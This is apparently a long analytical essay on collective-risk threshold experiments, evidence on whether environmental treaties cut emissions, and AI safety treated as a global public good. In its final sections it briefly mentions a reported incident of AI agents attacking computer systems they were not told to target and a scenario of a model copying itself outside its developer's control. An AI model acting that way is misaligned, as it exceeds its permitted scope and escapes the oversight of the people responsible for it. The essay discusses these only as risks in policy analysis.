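Those players chose only once, whereas governments can watch one another for decades. In an older experiment, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008, *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*) gave six players €40 each and asked them to raise €120 together over ten rounds. In each round a player could pay €0, €2 or €4. If the group missed the target, its members had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance, depending on the treatment, of losing whatever money they had left.

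If everyone paid €20, each player kept €20. If nobody paid, each could expect to keep €4 at a 90% probability of loss, €20 at 50%, and €36 at 10%. Missing the target at 10% was therefore sensible rather than a failure to cooperate, and the group clearly gained by reaching it only at 90%. Even at 90%, only about half of the groups succeeded. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* reports that most of the groups that failed missed by a small margin, which was the worst result because they had paid and could still lose the rest.

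Groups did better in later versions of the 90% treatment. In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018), Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues ran the game with visitors to a fair in Barcelona, and every group reached the target. In *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization* (2020), Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues left out any mention of the climate, and over 65% of their groups succeeded. The experimental results vary too much for anyone to predict from them how often a known threshold will produce cooperation.

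Fernández Domingos and colleagues also made some groups unsure when the game would end. Players in those groups contributed earlier but shared the cost less equally, and fewer groups succeeded when the timing was most uncertain.

Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2011), in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, studied what happens when players don't know how likely each possible threshold is. They used the six-player game, in which players lost 90% of their remaining money if the group fell short. All ten groups succeeded when they knew the threshold was €120. In four other treatments, the threshold could be anything from €0 to €240, in steps of €20. The experimenters told players the odds in two of these treatments. In the other two, choices by other participants had altered or set the odds, and neither the players nor the experimenters knew what the resulting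 odds were.

Because chance determined the actual threshold, the fairest comparison is how many groups paid at least €120. Two in ten did so in each treatment with known odds, compared with one in ten in one treatment with unknown odds and none in the other. A bad start was hard to recover from. In the treatment where no group reached €120, the group that paid least put in €6 in the first round and €26 in total, while the group that paid most put in €14 in the first round and €118 in total.

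### Whether early warnings would help

Scientists may be able to narrow the uncertainty about a tipping point as it approaches, for example by detecting that the system is recovering more slowly from disturbances. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether such a warning can get groups to cooperate after they have started under wide uncertainty. They put 240 people at the University of Western Australia into groups of six, gave each player $40, and had them play ten rounds. Two of the four treatments included an unexpected warning before the sixth round.

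| Treatment | Possible thresholds at first | After round 5 | Average paid by the group | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | $120 | $120 | $119 | 90% |
| Uncertain | $0–240 | $0–240 | $101 | 42% |
| Wide warning | $0–240 | $84–156 | $109 | 38% |
| Narrow warning | $0–240 | $108–132 | $124 | 61% |

The wide warning barely changed what people paid. It also ruled out the low thresholds that most groups would have met anyway, which helps explain why groups were no more likely to meet the threshold than they were without a warning.

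Groups that received the narrow warning paid significantly more in the second half of the game than groups that received no warning. Their chance of avoiding catastrophe rose from 42% to 61%, but with only ten groups per treatment, the increase was not statistically significant. Each group could have eliminated the risk by paying $132, or $22 per member, but only two did. Most seem to have aimed for the middle of the range, which still leaves a 50% risk.

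Repeated play softened the effect of uncertainty. Hurlstone and colleagues calculated that self-interested players facing the full $0–240 range would pay about $11 between them, but the players paid $101. Dannenberg and colleagues' version had thresholds €20 apart, so one player holding back €2 could drop the group a whole step. Self-interested players can sustain €100 in that version, and groups facing equal odds for every step paid about €101. People behaved almost identically in the two experiments despite quite different incentives. They may have been responding to one another, or aiming for an obvious target, rather than calculating what each extra dollar was worth to them.

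Real warnings may also come too late for countries to stop, because the surest way to locate a tipping point is to get close to it.

### Agreeing on who pays

In most of these games, all players started with the same amount. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, tested unequal groups in a version with a known target of €120 and a 50% chance of losing everything if the group missed it. The computer chose the contributions in the first three rounds. In unequal groups, three of the six players contributed €12 each and had €28 left, while the other three contributed nothing and still had €40. In equal groups, everyone contributed €6. Players in some groups could also make two non-binding announcements of how much they planned to pay.

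| Groups that reached the target | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

If everyone in an unequal group had paid €2 in each remaining round, the rich players would have kept €26 and the poor ones €14. The poor could expect the same €14 by paying nothing and accepting the risk of a loss, so they had no reason to cooperate unless the rich paid more. In the successful groups the rich paid more, and over the whole game rich and poor each contributed about €20. In the groups that failed, the rich contributed €12.83 on average and the poor €18.17.

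The samples are so small that a gap as large as five successes to two, in the same direction, would arise about one time in six even if inequality made no difference. The finding about who paid what in successful groups is better evidence of why groups succeed.

People's sense of fairness may not be enough to reach the target. Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues (2023), in *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, asked players in groups of four with unequal amounts of money what each should pay, and found that the group would miss its target if everyone paid what they thought fair. The poorer players also gave a larger share of their money, as they did in Barcelona, where players who started with €20 gave about 71% of it and those who started with €60 gave about 47%. Countries likewise decide their own fair share under the Paris Agreement, so the total can fall short even if each country sincerely believes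 it is doing its part.

### What a treaty could add

Players in these experiments could make pledges but couldn't sign an enforceable agreement, so the experiments test whether fear of a threshold is enough to make them cooperate without one. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when the threshold is very uncertain, countries need to enforce cooperation themselves, as the members of the Montreal Protocol did with trade restrictions.

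Fear of a threshold can make cooperation easier to enforce. In the 140–160 game, a player who withholds an expensive chip saves €1 and expects to lose €0.80, so a penalty of just over €0.20 for each missing chip would sustain full cooperation. With a range of 100–200, the penalty would have to exceed €0.80. Better science could therefore help a treaty even if it never reduced uncertainty enough to make cooperation self-enforcing, but someone would still have to be willing to impose the penalty.

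### From students to states

Governments have far more at stake than students do, which should help them cooperate. If each player stood to lose €30 instead of €15, the dividing line would double to 31.6 chips, and even the 135–165 game would become a coordination problem. But a government may have to pay now to prevent a loss decades later. If the €15 loss were 50 years away and a government discounted the future at 2% a year, it would count as about €5.57 today. The dividing line would fall to 5.9 chips, and the 145–155 game would become a prisoners' dilemma.

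The number of countries matters too. If 190 countries, instead of ten, equally shared the same total loss of €150 and the benefits of each chip, each country would lose only €0.79, and the dividing line would be about 0.8 chips. Scientists would have to locate the threshold to within about half a percent. A country that bore a tenth of the world's loss would be in the same position as one of the students, so the experiments are a better guide to talks among a few large economies than to talks among all countries. Milinski told the news agency Inter Press Service that cooperation declines as groups get larger and that real climate negotiations are much more complicated than his game.

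More communication might offset some of this. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports better results when players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected, although determined free riders ignored these messages.

Diplomats also act on behalf of others, and voters may punish a leader who agrees to pay more than other countries do. In a laboratory experiment, Milinski (2015), *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, divided 18 players into six "countries" of three. Extortionate strategies, which push others into contributing more, did best. This danger already exists with a known threshold, where a country can hold back and leave the rest to make up the difference.

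The largest doubt is whether the climate has a single threshold. Ice sheets, ocean currents and forests may each have their own, at levels nobody knows precisely. If so, each extra tonne of carbon dioxide slightly raises the chance of crossing one, and the incentives are much like those of gradual warming. *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?* (Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2016) shows that the way risk falls as contributions rise can strongly affect whether cooperation is feasible.

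Barrett and Dannenberg cite an estimate that puts the critical concentration of carbon dioxide for the polar ice sheets alone anywhere between 350 and 550 parts per million. They suggest that, if their model holds and this range is too wide to support cooperation, countries would let concentrations rise past 550.

Governments have tried to set a clearer threshold by agreement. The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 set a limit of 2°C, and a year later in Cancun negotiators were already discussing 1.5°C. Both limits give countries a target, but scientists have not identified either as the point where catastrophe begins, so a government has little reason to expect disaster if warming exceeds the target by a tenth of a degree.

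## Whether environmental treaties change what states do

According to *Success or failure?*, an article in the online magazine Climate Foresight, emissions under the Kyoto Protocol fell by between 7% and 12.5%, more than the 5.2% that members had promised overall. But a large part of the fall came from the former Soviet Union, where heavy industry collapsed in the early 1990s, years before governments negotiated the treaty. Russia and Ukraine had promised only to stay at their 1990 levels and were already far below them, so they could keep their promise without doing anything.

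Governments choose which treaties to join and help write the terms, so they often commit to what they would have done anyway. To find out what a treaty achieved, researchers have to estimate what its members would have done without it.

### What high compliance proves

The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states usually keep their treaties, and that fear of punishment is rarely the reason. Governments negotiate terms they can accept, their officials then follow the rules by habit, and most states accept that they ought to keep their word. When a state does break a treaty, the cause is usually vague wording, a lack of money or expertise, or the time it takes to change an economy. Chayes and Chayes therefore recommended regular reporting, technical help and persuasion over sanctions, which they thought were costly and rarely worked.

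George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 with *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They accepted that compliance was high but argued that it was high because most treaties require little. The important measure is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. Deeper treaties make cheating more tempting and so need stronger enforcement.

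In the ten-country example, the temptation to defect grows quickly. The last column gives what one country would gain by dropping back to 40 units while the others complied.

| Abatement required of each country | Net benefit to each if all comply | Gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3,800 | 0 |
| 80 | 7,200 | 200 |
| 200 | 15,000 | 3,200 |
| 400 | 20,000 | 16,200 |

A treaty requiring 80 units would nearly double each country's net benefit, and a country would gain only 200 by breaking it. Habit or embarrassment might be enough to outweigh that gain, but they are much less likely to outweigh the 16,200 a country would gain by breaking a more ambitious treaty. Chayes and Chayes could therefore be right about modest treaties, and Downs and colleagues about ambitious ones.

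The compliance rate is a poor measure of success in either case. If a treaty required 400 units and every member managed only 200, all ten would violate it, but each would get 15,000 instead of 3,800.

### How researchers construct a comparison

Suppose emissions fall from 100 to 80 in a treaty's member countries and from 100 to 90 elsewhere. The simplest method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the outsiders' change from the members' and attributes the remaining 10 to the treaty. This is correct only if emissions in both groups would have followed the same path without the treaty. If members were already cutting emissions faster and would have reached 82 anyway, the treaty reduced their emissions by only 2.

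One method, a selection model, tries to correct for unmeasured influences, such as strong public concern, that could affect both treaty membership and emissions. It first estimates how likely each country was to join, given its income, politics and other traits, and then uses that estimate to make the correction. The accuracy of the correction depends on how well the model explains why countries join.

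An instrumental variable is something that makes a country more likely to join a treaty but has no other connection with its emissions. Researchers estimate the treaty's effect using only the part of membership that this variable predicts, which roughly substitutes for assigning countries to the treaty at random. Variables with no other connection to emissions are hard to find.

A synthetic control is a weighted average of countries outside the treaty, with weights chosen so that its emissions before the treaty match one member's as closely as possible. The gap between the two after the treaty begins is the estimated effect. Researchers then repeat the comparison for countries that never joined. If the gaps for those countries are equally large, the member's gap could easily be due to chance.

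### Ozone

In 1997 James Murdoch and Todd Sandler examined how much countries had cut their emissions of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, between 1986 and 1989. The Montreal Protocol required only a freeze at 1986 levels from the middle of 1989, with cuts to follow in the 1990s. Murdoch and Sandler found that richer countries had made larger early cuts, and that the overall pattern was consistent with each country following its own interest. They concluded that the treaty may at first have been largely symbolic.

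This supports Barrett's view that the gain from cooperating over ozone was small, at least for rich countries. But governments signed the treaty in 1987, and companies that expected a phase-out had a reason to start cutting early. Some of the cuts that Murdoch and Sandler attributed to self-interest may therefore have been responses to the treaty. Their data also end before the members tightened the limits and began paying developing countries to comply.

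Later estimates of the treaty's effect are much larger. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world without CFC controls, assuming that CFC production would grow by 3% a year, and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would be gone by 2065. If countries would have cut production anyway, as Murdoch and Sandler's results suggest for the early years, the treaty prevented less damage than the simulation implies.

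Atmospheric measurements have since exposed a serious breach. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, although countries declared almost no production. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again, although other members imposed no trade sanctions on China. Chayes and Chayes would expect exposure to have this effect, but the treaty's threat of sanctions may also have helped.

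### Sulphur

The 1985 Helsinki Protocol required its members to cut sulphur emissions by 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova (2005) compared 19 European countries from 1980 to 1994. Members cut their emissions substantially, but the study found no significant effect from the protocol itself. The sample was small, and because all the countries were European, some non-members may have cut emissions in response to their neighbours' policies or technology. This would make the treaty look less effective than it was.

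Isaksen (2018), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, reached the opposite conclusion using synthetic controls drawn from around the world. She left out countries disrupted by the fall of communism. Between 1980 and 1994, twelve members emitted on average about 18% less than their synthetic counterparts. Eleven of the twelve were below their counterparts, and the average effect was statistically significant, though no single country's result was.

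The result depends heavily on the starting date. Isaksen starts in 1980, just after governments signed a general convention on air pollution, because countries may have begun cutting emissions in anticipation of binding limits. If she starts in 1987, when the Helsinki Protocol took effect, the estimate is small and statistically insignificant. Most of the gap had opened by 1985, when countries first signed the protocol. Either governments were preparing for the treaty or, as Isaksen acknowledges is possible, the governments that signed were those already making large cuts.

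France shows how hard it is to separate a treaty's effect from the effects of other policies. Its sulphur emissions fell much faster than those of its synthetic counterpart, a weighted mix of other countries, but France was also replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power under a programme it had begun in 1974. A mix of countries without such a programme could match France's emissions before 1980 and still be a poor guide to what they would have been afterwards without the treaty.

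Isaksen also found that two later protocols reduced emissions of nitrogen oxides by about 12% and of volatile organic compounds by 15% to 20%. Other work she reviews is less favourable to the treaties. Michael Finus and Sigve Tjøtta estimated in 2003 that the targets in the 1994 Oslo Protocol, which replaced Helsinki, were very close to what countries would have chosen out of self-interest.

### Kyoto and emissions moving abroad

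Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations*, asked whether countries that accepted binding Kyoto targets reduced their emissions or merely imported more carbon-intensive goods. A country's carbon footprint counts the emissions from making everything it consumes or invests in, wherever the goods were made. If Switzerland stops making steel and buys it from China, its domestic emissions fall but its footprint may not.

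Their instrumental variable was membership of the International Criminal Court. Countries that favour international institutions were more likely to accept both the court and a Kyoto target, but a court that tries war criminals should not affect emissions. The working-paper version, Aichele and Felbermayr (2011), compared 40 countries' averages for 1997–2000 with those for 2004–07.

Aichele and Felbermayr estimated that a Kyoto target reduced a country's domestic emissions by about 7% but did not lower its carbon footprint. The ratio of net carbon imports to domestic emissions rose by about 14 percentage points. A country that started with emissions of 100 and balanced carbon trade would then emit 93 at home and add a net 13 through imports, for a footprint of 106. They conclude that Kyoto had "at best no effect" on world emissions.

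In a separate study of trade between pairs of countries, Aichele and Felbermayr found that Kyoto targets increased the carbon embodied in imports from countries without targets by about 8%. This is some of the most direct evidence that a treaty with partial membership causes leakage. China's entry into the World Trade Organization at about the same time could have produced a similar pattern, but leaving China out of the 2011 analysis barely changed its trade results. A larger limitation is that its data stop in 2007, the year before countries had to start meeting their targets.

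In *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, Almer and Winkler (2017) found very little evidence that Kyoto reduced even domestic emissions. They argue that earlier estimates are unreliable because emissions in countries with and without targets were already moving in different directions before the treaty. In the working-paper version (Almer and Winkler 2015), they built two synthetic counterparts for each of 15 Western countries, one from countries without targets and one from American states. The only significant reduction in their main results was in Belgium, in a single year.

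Some of the matches are poor, though. By 2010 Norway's emissions were 77% higher than those of its American counterpart, and it is hard to believe that Kyoto caused this. American emissions had fallen during the recession and as cheap shale gas replaced coal, which may have made the comparison misleading. The tests were also too weak to detect small effects. Britain's emissions in 2010 were 54% above those of its counterpart built from other countries, and even that gap had a 30% probability of arising by chance, so the tests could easily have missed a real cut of 7%.

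Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, estimated that members' emissions, taken together, were about 7% lower than they would have been without Kyoto. Her method, generalised synthetic control, uses countries without targets to estimate the effect of shared shocks, such as changes in oil prices, and allows each member to respond to them differently. Her data cover 153 countries from 1995 to 2012, a period that includes the years when the targets applied. It also includes the financial crisis, which hit many rich countries especially hard and could account for some of the difference.

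Pooling the members explains part of the disagreement with Almer and Winkler, since an average can reveal an effect too small to detect in any one country. It can't explain all of it, because Almer and Winkler found that the members' average emissions were also no lower than expected. The choice of comparison countries seems to matter as much as the method. Countries without targets could sell emission credits to countries with targets, so Kyoto may have led some of the comparison countries to cut emissions too.

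The evidence is clearer for one of the policies that Europe used to meet its targets. Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union emissions trading system reduced CO2*, estimate that the EU's carbon market prevented about 1.2 billion tonnes of emissions between 2008 and 2016. This was 3.8% of total emissions, and almost half of the reduction that EU governments had promised under Kyoto. However, the EU can fine companies that break the market's rules, and its governments might have created the market without Kyoto.

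### Recent estimates, including for Paris

Nguyen, Ngo and Tiwari (2026), in *International environment agreements and emissions reduction*, used a newer form of difference-in-differences that allows for countries joining in different years. With data on 197 countries from 1990 to 2020, they found that ratifying Kyoto lowered emissions by about 9%. They found no clear effect from the Doha Amendment, which set a second round of targets for 2013 to 2020.

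Both results are hard to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues count every country that ratified Kyoto as affected by it, including China and others that had no binding target, so the 9% does not measure the effect of accepting a target. They also say that every country ratified, although the United States never did. The Doha Amendment formally took effect on the last day of 2020, when their data end.

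The Paris Agreement is harder to study because nearly every country joined within a few years, leaving almost no countries outside it for comparison. Each country also chose its own target, so an ambitious pledge may reflect a policy the government had already planned. Tiloka de Silva and Silvana Tenreyro reported in 2021 that the agreement's effects were not yet evident in the data.

*Heterogeneous impacts of climate agreements* compares groups of countries under Kyoto and Paris between 1990 and 2020. Emissions fell consistently in the EU and in the OECD, whose members are mostly rich. They rose in the large emerging economies, but more slowly than output. These differences could have arisen without either treaty. The data also cover only a few years after Paris, including the first year of the pandemic, so they provide little basis for judging what the agreement has achieved.

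### Comparing treaties in different fields

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on treaties of all kinds. In an article for Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for global democracy, Hoffman says the team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records to find 224 studies. They combined the results of the 82 better ones and found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects.

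Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature negotiators can choose that showed potential to make other treaties, including environmental ones, more effective. This supports Downs and colleagues. But Hoffman and colleagues also found that successful treaties worked through norms and states' influence on one another, which is closer to what Chayes and Chayes proposed.

Trade treaties may do better because they are easier to enforce. If one country raises its tariffs, its partner can raise tariffs on that country alone, but a country that responds to a polluter by polluting more harms everyone. The success of trade treaties therefore does not show that the same penalties would work for the climate.

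The review's main finding is also open to challenge. A study that finds no significant effect may have had too few countries to detect one, and combining studies cannot remove a bias that most of them share. The research on sulphur shows how much a different starting date can change a result. Governments may also accept penalties only in treaties they already expect to keep. If so, treaties with penalties would do better even if the penalties did not change what governments do.

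### Which predictions the record supports

Barrett's claim that staying out of a treaty is a bigger problem than cheating on it fits the history of Kyoto. The United States never ratified it. Canada withdrew, and Almer and Winkler estimate that its target had not reduced its emissions in the years before it left. Evidence from Kyoto also supports the prediction that pollution will move to countries outside a treaty. The Oslo targets and the first years of the Montreal Protocol are consistent with the view that governments readily agree to what already suits them.

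The most pessimistic claim, that treaties without penalties change nothing, has less support. The Helsinki Protocol had no penalties, and its members made large emissions cuts. But these cuts are evidence against the claim only if members made them in response to the negotiations, and the evidence on timing doesn't establish that.

Thirty-seven industrialised countries accepted Kyoto targets, many more than the three that join in the basic model. This does not refute the model, because it predicts three only when members do whatever is best for them jointly. Barrett would expect a broad treaty with weak targets, and Finus and Maus would recommend one.

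An estimate of a treaty's effect on emissions does not show how deep the cooperation was. If a country would have cut its emissions by 3.5% on its own, cutting another 7% triples its abatement, just as joining a three-country treaty does in the basic model. If it would have cut them by 14%, another 7% increases its abatement by only half. Researchers also can't observe what full cooperation would have achieved, so they can't say what share of the possible gain a treaty captured.

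The predictions about farsighted countries are even harder to test, because departures from demanding treaties have been rare.

These comparisons also cannot capture effects that a treaty has on every country. Almer and Winkler point out that measuring Kyoto's total effect would require a second Earth without it. If a treaty makes clean technology cheaper and non-members adopt it too, emissions fall among members and non-members, and a method that subtracts one group's change from the other's will miss the reduction they share. Such studies would therefore miss almost all of the effect of the catalytic cooperation that Hale describes, even if it worked well.

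## The view that AI safety is a global public good like emission cuts

Some writers on artificial intelligence think its developers are in much the same position as countries that pollute. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build most of the world's frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A disaster caused by one of these systems could harm people who had never used it, in countries that had no part in building it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, lists loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption among the risks. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he also cited a recent incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems they had not been told to target.

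A developer can reduce such risks through restraint, which here means accepting a cost to delay or limit a system's development or release, or to make either safer. According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), a careful developer spends more on testing and research, may have to abandon a lucrative product, and can lose the advantages of being first, such as keeping customers who find it troublesome to switch.

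### The case for the likeness

A lower risk of an AI catastrophe has both properties of a public good. It would protect people in Brazil without reducing protection for people in Japan, and nobody could withhold it from either country. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2024 statement from a meeting of Chinese and Western AI scientists in Venice that called for governments to recognise AI safety as a global public good.

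The incentives also seem to resemble those for emission cuts. Suppose a six-month delay would cost a developer $2 billion and lower the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. If the disaster would do $1 trillion of damage, the delay is worth $10 billion to the world. But a company worth $100 billion can lose no more than that, so the delay is worth at most $1 billion to its owners. They would do better to release the system on time.

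No world authority can order the delay. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, says each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. National rules can also disappear when governments change. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a 2023 US executive order that required companies building powerful AI to share safety details with the government. President Trump rescinded the order in 2025.

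A developer bears part of the risk it creates, and its home country bears more. If that country would suffer a quarter of the damage, the delay is worth $2.5 billion to it, and its government has reason to require the delay whatever other governments do. Blomquist and colleagues note that powerful states may form what Olson called a "privileged group", whose members gain enough from a public good to provide it themselves. Such states would still provide too little of it. If the delay cost $3 billion, this government would not require it, although the delay would make the world $7 billion better off.

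The share of the harm that a developer bears also depends on the kind of disaster. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the company's executives too, so an executive who believed a delay would make that less likely might accept a large financial loss to delay. They would have less reason to accept it if they expected a rival to build the same system anyway.

### Safety that pays for itself

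Customers pay more for products that work reliably, and companies that release dangerous ones can face lawsuits, regulation and a damaged reputation. Askell and colleagues argue that AI companies therefore have some reason to invest in safety even without an agreement. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models one such case, in which a company supplies an AI model to several competing firms. The paper assumes that the supplier is not liable for accidents and suffers no direct loss of reputation. But unsafe behaviour by the model raises the firms' costs, so both they and the supplier can still profit from making it safer.

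These incentives are weakest for the harms that worry people most. Askell and colleagues point out that customers can't easily judge how safe a complex system is, and that many of the people it could harm are not customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI-generated intimate images, whose victims have no dealings with the company that made the system. The largest disasters would also cost more than any company or insurer could pay.

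Drug companies also gain by reaching the market first, yet they do not all race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and market pressure make those companies bear more of the cost of their failures. Governments could make AI companies do the same, at least within their own borders. Without such rules, self-interested safety work resembles emission cuts made for cleaner local air, which fall well short of what would be best for everyone.

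### Dividing AI safety into parts

This section has so far treated AI safety as one good, but the term covers several activities. In *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, de Neufville (2021) summarises a review he wrote with Seth Baum. For each problem, they ask whether individual and collective interests diverge, whether people can be excluded from the good or use it up, and whether one actor's effort is enough. Government regulation, markets and self-organisation can each help, but de Neufville and Baum find that none is likely to solve every problem.

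The table applies similar questions to five parts of AI safety.

| Part | Who benefits | Can others be excluded? | How efforts combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety research | Developers who use it, and the public | Not after publication | The best result matters most |
| Incident reports | Developers and users of similar systems | Yes, if companies share them privately | Roughly as a sum |
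| Shared standards | Everyone, if developers follow them | Not from the added safety | Developers must choose the same standard, then comply |
| Secure custody of models | The owner and anyone a thief could harm | Not from the added safety | The least secure developer matters most |
| Holding back from dangerous development | Everyone at risk | No | As a sum, or according to the least cautious developer |

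Efforts to report incidents combine most like emission cuts, and restraint sometimes does too. Research and custody efforts combine differently, and standards resemble emission cuts only if they are costly to follow.

### Research, and the danger of sharing it

An essay published by AI Impacts (2016), a group that studies the future of AI, applied the categories in Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* to artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). It classified the technical problem of making such a system safe as a "single best effort" good, like defending the Earth against an asteroid. According to the essay, one country's success would benefit everyone, so governments would probably make a substantial attempt if they were not racing one another.

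A country that pays for a best-shot good alone stops well short of the best level, so even a substantial attempt may be too small. Safety research also has large initial costs, and much of the benefit goes to other developers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers public grants essential for this reason, but suggests that compulsory insurance might also help. If AI companies had to join an insurer they jointly owned, they would in effect fund safety research together.

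Safety research also differs from deflecting an asteroid because its success doesn't automatically protect everyone. A safety method protects people only from the systems whose developers use it, and a developer may leave it out if it makes a system slower or more expensive to run. Discovering a method can therefore be a best-shot problem even though getting everyone to use it is closer to a weakest-link problem.

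De Neufville says that interests are usually easy to align when a good can be limited to those who pay and is not used up. A company could sell a safety tool on these terms, but a developer that did not buy it would remain dangerous to everyone else, so withholding it would defeat much of the purpose. Countries that threaten to withhold clean technology from a polluter have the same problem.

Some safety research also makes AI more powerful, a less familiar problem that Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". Learning how a model reaches its answers, for instance, could help a developer supervise it but also help others build riskier applications. If a published method cut the yearly chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1% per advanced system, but also raised the number of developers with one such system from two to six, the expected number of accidents would rise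 from 0.04 a year to 0.06. An emission cut has no comparable effect, because it doesn't give other countries knowledge they could use to pollute.

The paradox doesn't apply to every safety measure. Blomquist and colleagues list incident procedures, shutdown mechanisms, access controls and tests for harmful content among those that can be separated from capability. For more sensitive advances, they suggest selective sharing, perhaps through trusted intermediaries. They also warn that calling safety a public good could discourage private research, because companies might be expected to give away results they had paid for.

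### Reports, standards and custody

A company that reports an accident helps others with similar systems avoid the same mistake, but bears the embarrassment and legal risk itself. Each report can reveal a different fault, so the benefits add up, although repeated reports of the same fault add very little. Accident reporting is therefore close to the emissions model. Unlike clean air, however, reports can be shared only among companies that agree to contribute, and a company that doesn't report can be excluded.

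Standards are harder to classify. Blomquist and colleagues class developing safety assessment standards as an aggregate effort and compare it to controlling CFCs, because developers could move to countries with looser rules. Barrett classes standards such as those for measuring time as coordination problems, where nobody gains by deviating from what the others use. Agreeing on a common format for test results is also a coordination problem, but agreeing to withhold any model that fails the test is different because a company with a failing model would gain by ignoring the agreement.

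Secure custody means preventing anyone from stealing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Someone who copies them can run the model without its owner's safeguards. Suppose five developers hold similar models, four with a 2% yearly chance of theft and one with a 20% chance. The chance that no model is stolen in a given year is 74%. If the four careful developers halve their risk, it rises only to 77%, but if the careless one matches their original 2%, it rises to 90%. Barrett classifies the security of nuclear materials as a weakest-link good for similar reasons. Developers also have a strong private motive to prevent theft, since a thief takes their most valuable product, though this motive disappears if they choose to publish the weights.

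Blomquist and colleagues suggest that AI safety could begin with national rules, and they see nuclear safety as a hopeful precedent. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led the United States to improve its own reactors, and these improvements later contributed to international standards. The comparison works best for accidents that are mostly local, because a government has good reason to prevent those for its own citizens' sake. It works less well for a system that could harm many countries at once.

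They also compare monitoring of AI development to disease surveillance, which has to cover every country because an outbreak can start anywhere. As with disease, though, a country can partly protect itself, for example by securing its hospitals and power grid against cyberattacks, so its safety depends less on the country with the weakest monitoring.

### Preparing for failure

Most safety measures aim to prevent a disaster. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that companies' policies neglect how developers, governments and infrastructure operators would respond together if prevention failed. He considers the capacity for a joint response a public good too, since its benefits spread widely while a few organisations would bear the cost of slowing development or keeping emergency resources ready.

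Mengesha proposes a registry run by a public authority. Independent experts would write scenarios, such as a model copying itself outside its developer's control, and each organisation would file a plan stating what would make it act and what it would do. The authority would look for gaps and incompatible plans. Organisations with good plans could get easier access to public computing resources, and those that failed to act as promised could forfeit a bond. Mengesha takes his precedents from other fields, including the International Health Regulations, which require countries to report certain health threats within a fixed time. He thinks the AI field cannot rely on learning from accidents as those fields did, because the accidents could be too severe and leave too little time to respond.

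Part of Mengesha's argument rests on Barrett and Dannenberg's threshold experiments. In those experiments, cooperation survived uncertainty about the consequences of crossing the threshold. When the threshold's location was too uncertain, players had a selfish reason to hold back even if they were sure the others would contribute. Mengesha says instead that either kind of uncertainty makes cooperation collapse, because people doubt that others will act.

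A registry of plans would therefore help most if the organisations were in an assurance game. If they would rather free-ride, the scheme would have to rely on the bond. A national authority can collect a bond from a company, but not easily from another state. Mengesha accepts that a global scheme is unrealistic for now and recommends starting with national registries and small groups. He also warns that organisations might file impressive plans they have no ability or intention to carry out.

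### Holding back

AI Impacts treated restraint as a separate problem from research. It worried mainly that a government controlling a superintelligence would keep the benefits for its own country or political allies. It called protection against this a "mutual restraint" good, like nuclear non-proliferation, and hoped for a taboo similar to the one on using nuclear weapons. Part of this problem is bargaining over how to divide wealth, which is not a public good because what one country keeps is unavailable to the others. AI Impacts also assumed that governments would lead development, but companies still do.

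Blomquist and colleagues sort AI safety into aggregate, weakest-link and best-shot efforts, with no separate category for restraint. They may not need one, because efforts at restraint can combine in more than one way. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the danger of misuse depends on the safeguards each system's developers put in place. If five systems each carry a separate 1% risk of causing a disaster, withholding any one of them lowers the total risk from about 5% to 4%, just as an emission cut has the same effect whichever country makes it.

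The small number of frontier developers would then be an advantage. In the earlier treaty model, a treaty with three members closes 12% of the gap between separate action and full cooperation when there are ten countries, but 45% when there are five. However, most countries have no frontier developer and so have little to withhold, a problem that largely doesn't arise with emission cuts. Blomquist and colleagues note that developing countries may see safety rules as a barrier to their growth, as many saw limits on emissions.

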